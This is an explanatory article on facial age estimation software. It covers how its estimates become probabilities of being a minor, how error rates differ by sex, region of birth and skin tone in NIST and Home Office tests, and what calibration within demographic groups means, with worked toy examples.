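# Calibration within demographic groups for facial age estimation

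## How a face scan becomes a probability of being under age

Facial age estimation software estimates a person's age from an image of their face, without identifying them. Websites, shops and border authorities use it, or are testing it, where a rule depends on whether someone has reached a certain age. It makes mistakes, and these differ between women and men and between people from different parts of the world. An estimate of 21 therefore gives, at best, a probability that the person is at least 18, and the same estimate may give different probabilities for people from different groups.

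In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires sites that carry pornography, or content encouraging self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, to keep children out with "highly effective" age checks. The regulator, Ofcom, counts face scans among the methods that qualify. In a 2026 briefing, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, lists Instagram, PlayStation and OnlyFans among the services that use them, and mentions trials at supermarket self-checkouts. Apple has added a selfie check to iOS 27.2 for Australia, Brazil, Singapore and the UK, according to Biometric Update's *Apple adds facial age estimation to iOS as age assurance laws spread*. In *Facial Age Estimation*, a public guide of May 2026, the UK Home Office says it plans to test the software through 2026 and introduce it at the border in 2027 to help officers judge whether an asylum seeker without papers is a child.

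### From photograph to decision

A camera takes a picture, software converts it into numbers that describe the face, and a model trained on faces of known age converts those numbers into an age estimate. Face recognition compares two images to determine whether they show the same person, but age estimation needs only one, which the operator can then delete.

The estimate can be a numeric age, an age band or a probability of being over a threshold (*Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, a 2026 literature review). A single age matters most in the public tests run by NIST, the US standards institute. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) report and regularly update the results in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. Some developers also gave NIST a yes-or-no classifier for "over the limit", but it did no better than comparing an estimated age with the limit.

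Other estimators return a distribution, a range of possible ages weighted by how likely each is. David, Novikov and colleagues (2024), in *JAM*, describe a model that gives a mean and a standard deviation for each face. The mean is the best single guess, and the standard deviation grows when the model has less information.

The operator still has to turn either output into a decision. An operator that has to keep out under-18s sets a *challenge age* above the legal age, commonly 25, because accepting everyone with an estimate of 18 or more would let in a great many 16- and 17-year-olds. Anyone whose estimate is 25 or more then gets in, and everyone else goes to a further check, such as an identity document or a credit card.

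With a distribution, a system can use a finer rule and accept a person only if the lower end of the plausible age range is above 18. David and colleagues compared the two rules on 113,000 selfies from their company's customers, tuning both to accept about 81 percent of adults. The fixed cut-off at 25 had an error rate of 0.7 percent for minors, and the range rule had an error rate of 0.1 percent. This is a developer's test on its own data, but the gain has a plausible explanation, since a blurred photograph with an estimate of 26 is weaker evidence than a sharp one with the same estimate.

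### Two errors and their confusing names

An age check can make two kinds of error. The *minor acceptance rate* is the share of people under the legal age whom the system lets through without a further check. The *adult referral rate* is the share of people over the legal age whom the system sends for a further check. Raising the challenge age lowers the minor acceptance rate but raises the adult referral rate.

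The table gives figures from Hanaoka and colleagues for a 2025 algorithm by Cognitec, the Dresden company that the Home Office later chose as its supplier. The figures come from good-quality immigration-office photographs and are averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

| True age | Estimate of 25 or more | Estimate of 28 or more | Estimate from 25 to under 28 |
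|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 17 | 2.7% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 18 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 19 | 7.8% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 3.2% | 9.3% |

With a challenge age of 25, the check stops all but 2.7 percent of 17-year-olds, but it also sends seven in eight 20-year-olds to a further check. The referral rate for adults is much lower, 13.9 percent, when averaged over all ages from 18 to 71 with equal weight. Most of these referrals come from setting the challenge age above 18. Even a perfect estimator would refer about 13 percent of these adults, because seven of the 54 ages are below 25.

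The sources label the two kinds of error inconsistently. NIST calls an accepted minor a false positive and a referred adult a false negative. The Home Office used the opposite convention in an internal report from April 2025, calling a child classed as an adult a "False Reject" and an adult classed as a child a false accept, presumably because the claim being tested at the border is "I am a child". Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained that report and quoted it in the methodology of its 2026 investigation. The Home Office's public guide, issued a year after the internal report, follows NIST. David and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. Their results only make sense if a false positive is an accepted minor, but their commentary defines it as an adult flagged as under age.

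The consequences of an error also depend on the setting. Online, an adult whom the system refers has to produce a document or a card, or go without access, while a minor whom it accepts reaches material that the law meant to keep away from children. In a shop, the adult waits for a member of staff, while a missed minor results in an illegal sale. At the border, "accepting" a minor means treating a child as an adult with no further assessment. Such a child can end up sharing a bedroom with unknown adults and becomes liable to detention and forced removal, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*. The opposite mistake places an adult among children, so it may harm people other than the person scanned.

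### What the average error hides

Product comparisons usually lead with a different number, the *mean absolute error*, which is the average size of the error in years, whether the estimate is too high or too low. In a recent round of NIST results, the best figure for ages 13 to 17 was 1.45 years, according to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*. Even for a check with a seven-year margin, a low average error is little help in working out who gets through.

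Systems with the same mean absolute error can accept different shares of minors as adults, because the measure ignores whether an estimate is too high or too low. If one system estimates every 17-year-old to be 20, a second estimates them all to be 14, and a third estimates half to be 20 and half to be 14, all three have a mean absolute error of three years at that age. With a cut-off of 20, the first accepts all of the 17-year-olds, the second accepts none, and the third accepts half.

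The three systems differ in the direction of their errors. The *shift* is the mean signed error, or how many years too old or too young the estimates are on average. *Facial Age Estimation* (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025) lists it as "mean error" and recommends it for detecting over- or underestimation. In the example, the shifts are plus three, minus three and zero years. The system with zero shift still accepts half the minors because its estimates scatter around their average at a given true age. This scatter is called the *spread*. An operator who knows the shift can subtract it from the estimates, but the spread can't be removed this way.

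Real systems have both. In the leaked Home Office report, the best supplier's system estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18, an upward shift at the age that matters. To measure spread, Hanaoka and colleagues ran six algorithms on nearly 2,000 of the self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken daily since 2000. The size of the error had a standard deviation of about two years or more, even though the face, the pose and for long stretches the camera were the same. Some people look older than they are to software, as they do to other people, and the estimates for Kalina were about five years too high for reasons that NIST could not identify.

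A small average error can accompany many wrong decisions at other age thresholds too. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports a mean absolute error of 2.94 years and a false reject rate of 21.4 percent at a threshold of 60. A tolerance band around the threshold reduced that rate only to 11 percent.

### From an estimate to a probability

Suppose that a scan returns an estimate of 26. The chance that the person is under 18 depends on two further things: how estimates scatter at each true age, and the *age mix*, meaning how many people of each age come to be checked. Bayes' rule, the theorem for reasoning backwards from evidence to what produced it, combines them. Write $s(x \mid a)$ for the share of people of true age $a$ who get estimate $x$, and $m(a)$ for the share of people checked who are of age $a$. Then the *probability of minority* is

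$$P(\text{under 18} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a<18} s(x \mid a)\, m(a)}{\sum_{\text{all } a} s(x \mid a)\, m(a)}$$

The top line counts the minors who get this estimate, and the bottom line counts everybody who gets it.

The same age estimate from the same software can correspond to different probabilities of being a minor, depending on the ages of the people scanned. Suppose 1,000 people aged 17 and 1,000 aged 20 are scanned. Based on the Cognitec figures, 21 of the 17-year-olds and 93 of the 20-year-olds get an estimate from 25 to under 28, so 18 percent of the 114 people with that estimate are minors. If there are instead 1,000 people aged 17 and 9,000 aged 20, the estimate is given to 21 minors and 837 adults, and the probability drops to 2.4 percent. With 9,000 aged 17 and 1,000 aged 20, it is given to 189 minors and 93 adults, and the probability is 67 percent.

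Tests on people of known age show how the estimates scatter. NIST does not publish this scatter directly, but Lighthouse Reports calculated it for 16-year-olds with a subtraction like the one in the table's last column. The share estimated at 17 or more, minus the share estimated at 18 or more, is the share estimated at 17. Such figures hold only for similar pictures. When Lighthouse Reports analysed a 2026 version of Cognitec's software with a cut-off at 18, the software classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in immigration-office photographs, and more than two thirds in webcam pictures from border crossings. The recorded ages also have to be right. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* notes that accuracy against declared dates of birth measures agreement with the record, which may be false.

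The age mix depends on where the check happens, so a laboratory test cannot supply it. A supermarket on a weekday morning sees few 17-year-olds. Border officers assess the age of people whose age is already in doubt. POST cites Home Office statistics showing that 17 percent of the people officers first judged to be adults in the second half of 2025 later turned out to be children. Officers made those judgements without the software. A probability calculated for the supermarket would be badly wrong at the border.

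Estimators that return a distribution seem to offer a short cut. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026), which works with pictures of the back of the hand, treats the output as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and reads off the part above 18:

$$P(\text{18 or over}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{18 - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the formula gives a 79 percent probability of being an adult and so 21 percent of being a minor. These figures probably depend on an age mix even though none appears in the formula, because a model that learns to predict ages from training pictures also learns how common each age was among them. If the people at the checkout are older or younger than the people in the training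 set, the 21 percent will be wrong.

### When a probability can be taken at its word

A system's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the outcome occurs. If a system is calibrated over the whole population and gives 100 people a 30 percent probability of being minors, about 30 of them are minors. The same match holds at other probabilities, such as 5 or 60 percent. Calibration has to be checked by counting how many people are actually minors, because no formula guarantees it in advance.

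Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. If a tenth of a shop's customers are under 18, a system that assigned 10 percent to every face would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it couldn't distinguish children from adults. A calibrated probability does let an operator weigh the harm of letting minors through against the harm of referring adults. An operator who thinks letting one minor through is as bad as referring nine adults should refer anyone whose probability of being under 18 is above 10 percent, the point at which the expected harms are equal. A challenge age is a cruder way to make this decision because it sets a fixed estimated age, and the probability of being under 18 at that estimated age varies with the customers and the camera.

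The discussion so far assumes a single population, with one scatter and one age mix. NIST's measurements show that the scatter differs by sex and by region of birth, and the age mix may differ too. An estimate of 26 could therefore mean a different probability of being under age for a young woman from East Africa than for a young man from Eastern Europe. Should the conversion from estimate to probability depend on a person's group, or be the same for everyone?

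## How errors differ by sex, region of birth and skin tone

The most detailed public figures on group differences come from NIST. Hanaoka and colleagues run each submitted algorithm on about eleven million photographs from four sources: visa applications in Mexico, arrests in the United States, US border crossings and interviews at US immigration offices. The 28 August 2025 edition of their report covers 33 algorithms, counting each version from the same developer separately. They compare groups mainly on the immigration-office photographs, which show people from many parts of the world and come with a record of age, sex and country of birth.

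NIST sorts countries of birth into six regions, which with two sexes makes twelve groups. It uses region as a proxy for ethnicity instead of trying to read skin tone from the images. The regions cover less of the world than their names suggest. NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), a report card on one algorithm, lists 34 countries. East Africa covers only Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania. The list omits Eritrea, Syria and all of Western Europe, so a Black teenager born in London belongs to none of the twelve groups.

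### Girls and boys from six regions

Among 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms let through a larger share of girls than of boys when the challenge age was 25. For cognitec-000, the algorithm behind the Cognitec figures above, the rates were 1.4 percent for girls and 0.5 percent for boys. For yoti-003, from the British company Yoti, they were 5.6 and 0.8 percent. The exceptions were two algorithms by Neurotechnology and one by Daon.

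Hanaoka and colleagues point out that the collection isn't balanced by age and sex, which weakens this comparison. Because 17-year-olds get through far more often than 14-year-olds, more girls would get through if the girls in the collection were older than the boys, even if the software worked equally well for both.

Comparing people of the same age removes most of that problem. For five of the algorithms, the table gives the percentage of 17-year-olds estimated to be 25 or older, with NIST's margins of uncertainty.

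| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, East Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, East Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cognitec-000 | 8 ± 3 | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 0.6 ± 0.6 | 0.6 ± 0.6 | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| yoti-003 | 11 ± 3 | 12 ± 2 | 5 ± 2 | 1.2 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 0.6 | 0.6 ± 0.6 |
| dermalog-001 | 13 ± 3 | 14 ± 2 | 31 ± 5 | 10 ± 3 | 7 ± 1 | 4 ± 2 |
| neurotechnology-000 | 39 ± 5 | 24 ± 2 | 12 ± 3 | 76 ± 4 | 36 ± 2 | 6 ± 2 |
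| neurotechnology-001 | 8 ± 3 | 26 ± 2 | 14 ± 4 | 12 ± 3 | 37 ± 2 | 6 ± 2 |

Cognitec's rate for East African girls is about thirteen times its rate for either East African boys or East European girls. Because sex and region interact here, reporting results only by sex or only by region would understate how badly the software does on East African girls. In August 2025, Cognitec (2025) advertised the best average ranking of any developer across both sexes and all six regions. This is consistent with the table, because an average rank doesn't show how much results differ between groups.

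The rate for East European boys is zero because none of those in the sample got an estimate of 25 or more, but the margin of "± 0.0" doesn't make that rate certain. The smallest non-zero rate that any algorithm has for this group is 0.3 percent, which is probably one boy in about 330. Finding no cases among 330 boys is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9 percent. Even then, the rate for East African girls, taken at the bottom of its margin, would be more than five times as high.

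Some algorithms do worse on other groups than on East African girls. Dermalog-001 does worst on East European girls, and neurotechnology-000 let through about twice as many East African boys as girls. Among boys from all six regions, West Africans have the highest rate in 23 of the 33 algorithms. South Asians, East Africans and East Asians have the highest rate in three each, and East Europeans in one, though the margins often overlap. NIST concludes in its summary that an algorithm can perform well on some groups and poorly on others. An operator therefore can't assume that a correction for one product will suit another.

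NIST summarizes the inequality between groups with a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality and where zero means perfect equality. A buyer who relied on it alone would choose poorly, because it doesn't measure how high the error rates are. Hzailu-001 has the lowest coefficient over the six groups in the table, 0.15, but it let through 34 to 66 percent of 17-year-olds, depending on the group. Cognitec-000 has a coefficient of 0.74 but let through at most 8 percent in any group.

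### Shift or spread

A different age mix can't produce the gaps in the table. The minor acceptance rate of group $g$ at age 17, with a challenge age of 25, is

$$A_g(17) = \sum_{x \ge 25} s_g(x \mid 17)$$

where $s_g(x \mid 17)$ is the share of the group's 17-year-olds who get estimate $x$. The age mix $m(a)$, which Bayes' rule needs to turn an estimate into a probability, does not appear in this formula. It makes no difference whether a group contains many 17-year-olds or few.

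If the recorded ages are right, the software must be producing a different distribution of estimates for each group. More of one group's 17-year-olds may be close to their eighteenth birthday, but even a full year's difference in age would explain only a small part of a thirteenfold gap, since Cognitec's average rate rises only from 2.7 percent at 17 to 4.4 percent at 18.

Age estimates for two groups can differ in their average error or in their spread, and a single acceptance rate doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose that the estimates for 17-year-olds follow a bell curve. Cognitec's rate of 1.0 percent for East Asian boys would then fit an average overestimate of one year and a standard deviation of three years. Its rate of 8 percent for East African girls would fit either an average overestimate of 3.8 years with the same standard deviation, or an average overestimate of one year with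 a standard deviation of five. In the first case, an operator could bring the two groups into line by subtracting 2.8 years from the girls' estimates. In the second, subtraction could bring the girls' rate down to the boys' only by making the typical girl's estimate too low.

Biometric Update analysed the NIST results of 6 November 2026 and averaged the mean signed errors of the twelve groups over ages 14 to 52. Of all the algorithms, innovatrics-004 had the smallest gap between the groups with the highest and lowest averages, at 2.0 years. The gap was 2.1 years for idemia-002 and 2.4 years for cognitec-001, a newer version of the Cognitec software. Biometric Update calls this gap "demographic spread", although it measures differences in shift rather than scatter. The gap at age 17 may differ from this average, and scatter may also differ between groups.

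The better algorithms are fairly consistent in the direction of their errors for each group. They tend to overestimate the ages of East Africans, according to Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*, an analysis of NIST results from August 2026. For East Europeans, they tend to underestimate age or show little bias either way. In all groups, estimates are skewed somewhat towards middle age, so they tend to be too high for young people and too low for old people.

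Overestimating a group's ages makes its children less likely to be stopped, but it also makes its adults less likely to have to show a document. Biometric Update also looked at 24-year-olds under a challenge age of 25, averaging over algorithms. On the immigration-office photographs, about 51 percent of East European women passed, compared with 70 percent of East African men. With a legal age of 18, they were all entitled to pass, so about 49 and 30 percent of these adults were referred for a document check. On border photographs, the average pass rates ranged from about 47 to 80 percent.

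### Are the gaps closing?

Developers reduced some of the worst errors in 2026. In February, the US company ROC's algorithm roc_002 had the lowest mean absolute error yet for people from West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In May, new versions from Cognitec and Innovatrics had lower errors for East African women. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that disparities were falling among the newest algorithms.

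The February and May figures are average errors, and Biometric Update's August analysis names roc_002 as one of two accuracy leaders that markedly overestimate teenagers' ages. Minor acceptance rates are therefore a better guide, and the November results for these are mixed. On border photographs with a challenge age of 25, innovatrics-004 let through 0.8 percent of underage girls, down from 1.8 percent for the previous version, and 0.3 percent of boys, down from 0.5 percent. The shufti-001 update more than halved the rate for boys, to 2.9 percent, but raised the rate for girls to 13.8 percent.

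Biometric Update also found that only one of 61 products, idemia-003, had a rate below 1 percent for both sexes on every type of photograph, at both the UK threshold and a comparable US one. But the best rates are very low. Intellicheck-000 let through 0.2 percent of boys and 0.3 percent of girls on the border photographs, so a large gap between the sexes is evidently not inherent to the task.

### The Home Office tests

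These differences matter most where the people scanned come largely from groups whose ages the software gets wrong, as at the British border. The internal Home Office report of April 2025 covers tests of seven algorithms on 2.5 million images. Before the report leaked, Lighthouse Reports requested it under freedom of information law, but the Home Office refused, saying it needed a "safe space" to debate the issue.

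Most of the images were visa and residence-permit photographs, and a smaller subset showed asylum seekers. For about 500 people, officials also had pictures from the first encounter, when doubts about age usually arise. The report, as quoted in Lighthouse Reports' methodology, calls these pictures "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people. The overall results are therefore based mostly on better photographs than officers at the border will have.

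The report mainly discusses the supplier that performed best, and Lighthouse could not establish whether this was Cognitec. That supplier's software was less accurate on female faces than on male ones. The average error for men from Sub-Saharan Africa was double that of other groups, and for girls under 18 from the same region it was 4.6 years. Lighthouse concludes that the software could therefore estimate a 14-year-old girl to be an adult. The figure alone doesn't establish this. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* describes the 4.6 years as a mean absolute error, which would not show whether the estimates were too high or too low. The inference is plausible mainly because the same software tended to overestimate the ages of minors in general.

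Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group among the asylum seekers whose age officials assessed in 2025, according to Home Office data. Europeans made up less than 2 percent. An average over all 2.5 million images probably overstates how well the software would work on the people it is meant for.

Lighthouse then analysed Cognitec's software, using the results NIST published for the version submitted in April 2026. It focused on 16-year-olds because NIST's report cards give the curves it used only for ages 16 and 25. With the cut-off at 18, the software classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, compared with less than a quarter of East Europeans. It was more likely to class girls than boys as adults in the immigration-office photographs, but the reverse was true in the border photographs.

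Raising the challenge age reduced the number of children misclassified in every group, but it widened the relative gap between groups. At a cut-off of 18, a West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an East European one to be classified as an adult, and at 24 more than ten times as likely, because the East European rate falls faster as the cut-off moves away from the true age. The NIST table for the older cognitec-000 fits this pattern. At a challenge age of 25, the rate was 4 percent for West African boys aged 17 and zero for East European boys of the same age. A ratio of ten between two small rates may involve few children, so judging the harm requires both the ratio and the rates.

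The Home Office told Lighthouse that the software was an "assistive tool" that would not overrule human judgement. It said officers would treat people as children in uncertain cases until a further assessment, and that it had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the testing independently. It did not dispute the figures for particular groups. According to POST, the department has publicly acknowledged that performance can vary by ethnicity, skin tone, gender, place of birth and image quality. But it disbanded its scientific committee on age assessment days before announcing the plans. Tim Cole, an emeritus professor of medical statistics who sat on the committee, told Lighthouse he suspected the reason was that its members "would have been quite damning".

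It is hard to predict how much human judgement will limit the damage. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch pointed to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own. Officers who follow the software will carry its group differences into their own decisions, but there is little reason to buy the software if officers ignore it.

Cognitec told Lighthouse that it was "not allowed to comment" on the Home Office project, but said that demographic bias affects every algorithm in the NIST evaluation and that its own bias is low compared with algorithms of similar accuracy. The first claim is broadly right, although the disadvantaged groups vary. The second depends on the measure and the version. Among 17-year-olds in the August 2025 edition, cognitec-000 had a Gini coefficient of 0.74 over the six groups in the table, while idemia-001 and idemia-002, which had slightly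 lower average rates, had 0.59 and 0.65. The newer cognitec-001 does better, ranking third in Biometric Update's November analysis for the average size of its shifts over the twelve groups, at 0.7 years.

### Figures by skin tone

Region of birth and skin tone are easy to confuse. Biometric Update's article on the asylum debate reports higher errors for people with "darker skin" in Cognitec's NIST results, but those results are grouped by region of birth. Skin tone varies widely within South Asia or East Africa, and someone with dark skin may have been born anywhere.

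For several years, Yoti has published results by skin tone from tests on its own images. In 2020 it broke down its errors by sex and by the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it reacts to sunlight. The errors were highest for women with darker skin, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti publishes demographic data for Age Scan accuracy*. By December 2023, Yoti claimed "no material bias" for ages 6 to 17 and reported progress for people over 40, especially in the two darker of its three skin-tone groups (Yoti, 2023). In its July 2025 white paper, it reported a mean absolute error of 1.1 years for ages 13 to 17 and stated that it had minimised bias by gender and skin tone (Yoti, 2025).

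In that round, Yoti's software correctly estimated 99.3 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds to be under 21, and this share varied by 0.7 percent across the three skin-tone groups, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline*. The company described this as "no discernable bias". The variation is small relative to 99.3 percent, but it is as large as the average error rate, which is also 0.7 percent. If the error rates for the three groups were, say, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1 percent, they would average 0.7 with a range of 0.7, and the software would let through nearly three times the share of minors in the worst group as in the best. Few children would be affected in any group, but a claim about bias depends on how the groups' error rates compare.

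Yoti's results in its own tests also look much better than its results at NIST. For its November 2026 white paper, Yoti tested its software on its own selfies and found that 0.04 percent of 14- to 17-year-olds got through with a challenge age of 25, Biometric Update reports. On the immigration-office photographs, yoti-003 had let through 0.8 percent of boys and 5.6 percent of girls in that age group. The software has changed since then, and Yoti trains it mainly on close-cropped selfies, so part of the difference is to be expected. According to the white paper, results are comparable only when the images are alike. For the same reason, a finding of little bias on Yoti's selfies may not hold for passport-style photographs or images from a shop camera.

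Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025) also published a test report on Yoti. The report includes an assessment of technology readiness, on a scale that begins at basic research, and lists the company's certifications, white papers and participation in benchmarks such as NIST's. A readiness level can show that a product has moved beyond the laboratory, but it doesn't measure how often the product accepts minors of each skin tone.

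### Where the differences may come from

NIST does not claim to know why the groups differ. In its 2014 evaluation, it stated that its results for gender and ethnicity "do not determine cause" and mentioned cosmetics and plastic surgery as possible influences it had not studied. The current evaluation is also a closed-box test, in which researchers see the software's output but do not examine how it works, so the evidence about causes is indirect.

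Cognitec told Lighthouse that the reasons are complex and "often related to image quality issues". Image quality does affect the overall error. Algorithms do worse on NIST's border photographs, which often have poor lighting and a turned head. Cognitec's sex gap reverses between the two sets, which suggests that the type of photograph also affects the difference in error between women and men.

Image quality is a weaker explanation for the regional gaps, which also appear in the office photographs, taken with dedicated lighting, plain backgrounds and no glasses. A standard exposure could still suit some skin tones better than others, and Hanaoka and colleagues have not related the errors to measured sharpness, exposure or head position. But it would be surprising if exposure made Cognitec's rate for East African girls thirteen times its rate for boys from the same countries.

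The best evidence that the software itself is at fault comes from the two Neurotechnology algorithms. With the older one, 76 percent of East African and 84 percent of West African boys aged 17 passed the age check. With the newer one, 12 and 10 percent did. The rate for East Asian boys barely changed, from 36 to 37 percent. Both algorithms were given the same test and the same type of photograph, so the older one's high error rate on African boys can't have come mainly from bad pictures or from how the boys age.

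Training data is the most obvious possible cause. A model trained on few pictures of East African teenagers of known age has to estimate their ages from patterns it learned from other people's faces. The UK government's *Age Assurance Data Access Study*, published in March 2026, traces bias by gender, skin tone and ethnicity to gaps in training and testing data, and notes that pictures of children are especially hard to collect. The study is based on a literature review, expert consultations and legal advice, so its findings are informed opinion rather than experimental results. Neurotechnology may have added pictures or changed its model in some other way, and NIST's results can't show which. Cognitec's plans for reducing bias include more diverse training data, which suggests that the company doesn't attribute the bias entirely to image quality.

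Faces may also age differently. Hanaoka and colleagues list sun damage, creases and bone structure among the things an age estimator has to handle. Hardship may also matter for asylum seekers. Trauma can change a person's appearance, a spokesperson for the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium has said, according to Biometric Update. The leaked Home Office report also notes that stress from trauma or travel appears to affect accuracy. This couldn't be tested properly because the pictures from the first encounter were also the worst ones, so the effects of tiredness couldn't be separated from those of poor image quality.

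Differences in ageing and gaps in training data can both contribute to the same error. If 17-year-olds from one region do look older on average, a model trained on enough of them could learn what 17 looks like there. The difference shifts the model's estimates when it was trained on too few such faces, or when the cause of the difference is missing from the training pictures, as months of hardship on a journey usually would be. Ageing alone also doesn't easily explain why NIST's results vary between programs. Dermalog-001 does worst on East European girls and cognitec-000 on East African girls, and how people age can't by itself make one program overestimate the ages of the same faces that another underestimates.

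Wrong birth dates could create an apparent shift. If some recorded birth dates are later than the true ones, some people on file as 17 are older than that, and accurate estimates for them would count as too high. This may explain part of the shift for regions with patchy birth registration, but it is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. Idemia-002 estimated none of the East African boys in the sample to be 25 or older, which would be odd if many were really in their twenties.

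Gaps in training data probably explain much of the regional difference. Image quality probably adds to it and also affects the comparison between the sexes. There is less evidence about why the rates are higher among girls. Make-up is a possible explanation, but NIST left cosmetics out of the current evaluation as well.

### The missing calibration curves

NIST and Yoti both start with people of known age and report the ages estimated for them. An operator starts with the estimate and needs to know how likely the person is to be a minor. Calibration curves by group would show directly whether that probability holds for each group, but almost no source publishes them. For each probability a system outputs, such a curve gives the share of people who were minors, separately for groups such as East African women and East European men.

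Acceptance rates for minors can't simply replace a measure of calibration within each group. Suppose a system accepts 8 of 100 East African girls aged 17 and 32 of 100 East African women aged 20, but 1 of 100 East European boys aged 17 and 4 of 100 East European men aged 20. The acceptance rates for minors differ eightfold, yet in both groups one in five of the people accepted is a minor. If the system had accepted 19 of the East European men instead of 4, the share in that group would be one in twenty. To find out which case is closer to the truth, an operator would also need each group's acceptance rates at adult ages and the ages of the people in each group who are actually checked.

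## What it means for a probability to be calibrated within a group

*Calibration within groups* means that a system's probabilities are calibrated in each group separately. If it states a probability of 27 percent, then 27 percent of the women who receive that figure are minors, and so are 27 percent of the men. The same has to be true of every other probability the system gives. For each group $g$ and each probability $p$,

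$$P(\text{under 18} \mid \text{stated probability } p,\ \text{group } g) = p$$

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) states the condition in terms of the number of people in each group. For an age check, this means that if 200 women and 100 men are each given a 27 percent probability of being a minor, about 54 of the women and 27 of the men should be minors.

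*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) also mentions a weaker version, in which the share of minors must be the same in every group but need not equal $p$. If 40 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men given a 27 percent probability of being minors were in fact minors, the system would meet the weaker version but not the stronger one. Changing 27 to 40 would correct the error for everyone. The error would be harder to correct if the true share were 20 percent for men and 40 percent for women, because no single number would be right for both.

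### A toy model of shift, spread and age mix

Suppose that everyone whose age is checked is either 16 or 20, with equal numbers of each, and that estimates are normally distributed around the true age with a standard deviation of two years. The mean absolute error is then about 1.6 years. An error of this size is realistic, since *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* reports 2.07 years at its threshold of 18.

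An estimate of 19 is three years too high for a 16-year-old and one year too low for a 20-year-old. The logarithm of a bell curve's height falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so the log-odds of being 16 (the natural logarithm of the odds) are

$$\ln\frac{P(16 \mid 19)}{P(20 \mid 19)} = \frac{1^2 - 3^2}{2 \times 2^2} = -1$$

The odds are therefore $e^{-1}$, or 0.37 to 1, and the probability of minority is 0.37/1.37, or 27 percent.

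Now take a group whose estimates are $b$ years too old on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a share of minors $m$. At an estimate of $x$, the log-odds become

$$\frac{4\,(18 + b - x)}{\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{m}{1-m}$$

The table changes one quantity at a time and keeps the estimate at 19.

| Group | Log-odds of being 16 | Probability of minority |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −1 | 27% |
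| Estimates one year too old | 0 | 50% |
| Standard deviation of 3 years | −4/9 = −0.44 | 39% |
| 20 percent minors | −1 + ln(0.2/0.8) = −2.39 | 8% |

A system that learned from the baseline group how to convert age estimates into probabilities would assign a 27 percent chance of being a minor to anyone with an estimate of 19 in all four groups. That figure is correct only in the baseline group. In the group with shifted estimates, those for 16-year-olds centre on 17 and those for 20-year-olds on 21, so 19 is halfway between them. In the group with a wider spread, more 16-year-olds get an estimate of 19 or higher. In the last group, the software works as it does in the baseline group, but there are four adults for every minor, so a smaller share of the people with an estimate of 19 are minors.

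The three causes produce different patterns at other estimates. A shift towards older estimates makes the baseline probabilities too low everywhere, and a smaller share of minors makes them too high everywhere. A wider spread makes them too extreme. At an estimate of 17, the baseline conversion gives 73 percent, but the true figure is 61 percent if the standard deviation is three years. The errors from a wider spread cancel across the whole group, so comparing only averages would miss them: the average stated probability is exactly 50 percent, the same as the share of minors.

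A shift in a group's age estimates and a difference in its age mix can also offset each other. If the estimates are one year too old but only 27 percent of the group's members are minors, the shift adds 1 to the log-odds of being a minor and the age mix subtracts 1, so the baseline conversion is right for this group at every estimate. Measured shifts, such as those in NIST's results, are therefore a reason to suspect miscalibration, but they can't establish it unless the age mix is also known.

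In practice, a group's shift can differ between ages 16 and 20, and its scatter may not follow a bell curve. The definition still applies because it depends only on how stated probabilities compare with actual shares.

### Right for the pool, wrong for both groups

Suppose an operator serves two groups of equal size and uses one conversion for everyone. Group A is the baseline, and group B differs only in the one-year shift. The table gives the relative height of each bell curve at an estimate of 19. This height is proportional to the number of people who get that estimate.

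| | Aged 16 | Aged 20 | Share aged 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $e^{-9/8}$ = 0.32 | $e^{-1/8}$ = 0.88 | 27% |
| Group B | $e^{-4/8}$ = 0.61 | $e^{-4/8}$ = 0.61 | 50% |
| Both | 0.93 | 1.49 | 38% |

The pooled probability is 0.93/2.42, or 38 percent. It is correct for the population as a whole, but too high for group A and too low for group B. An operator who refers anyone above 30 percent will refer people from group A whose true probability is 27 percent. One who sets the limit at 40 percent will accept people from group B, half of whom are minors. The operator needs information that distinguishes the groups, because 38 percent is already the exact answer for the mixture and more pooled data won't change it.

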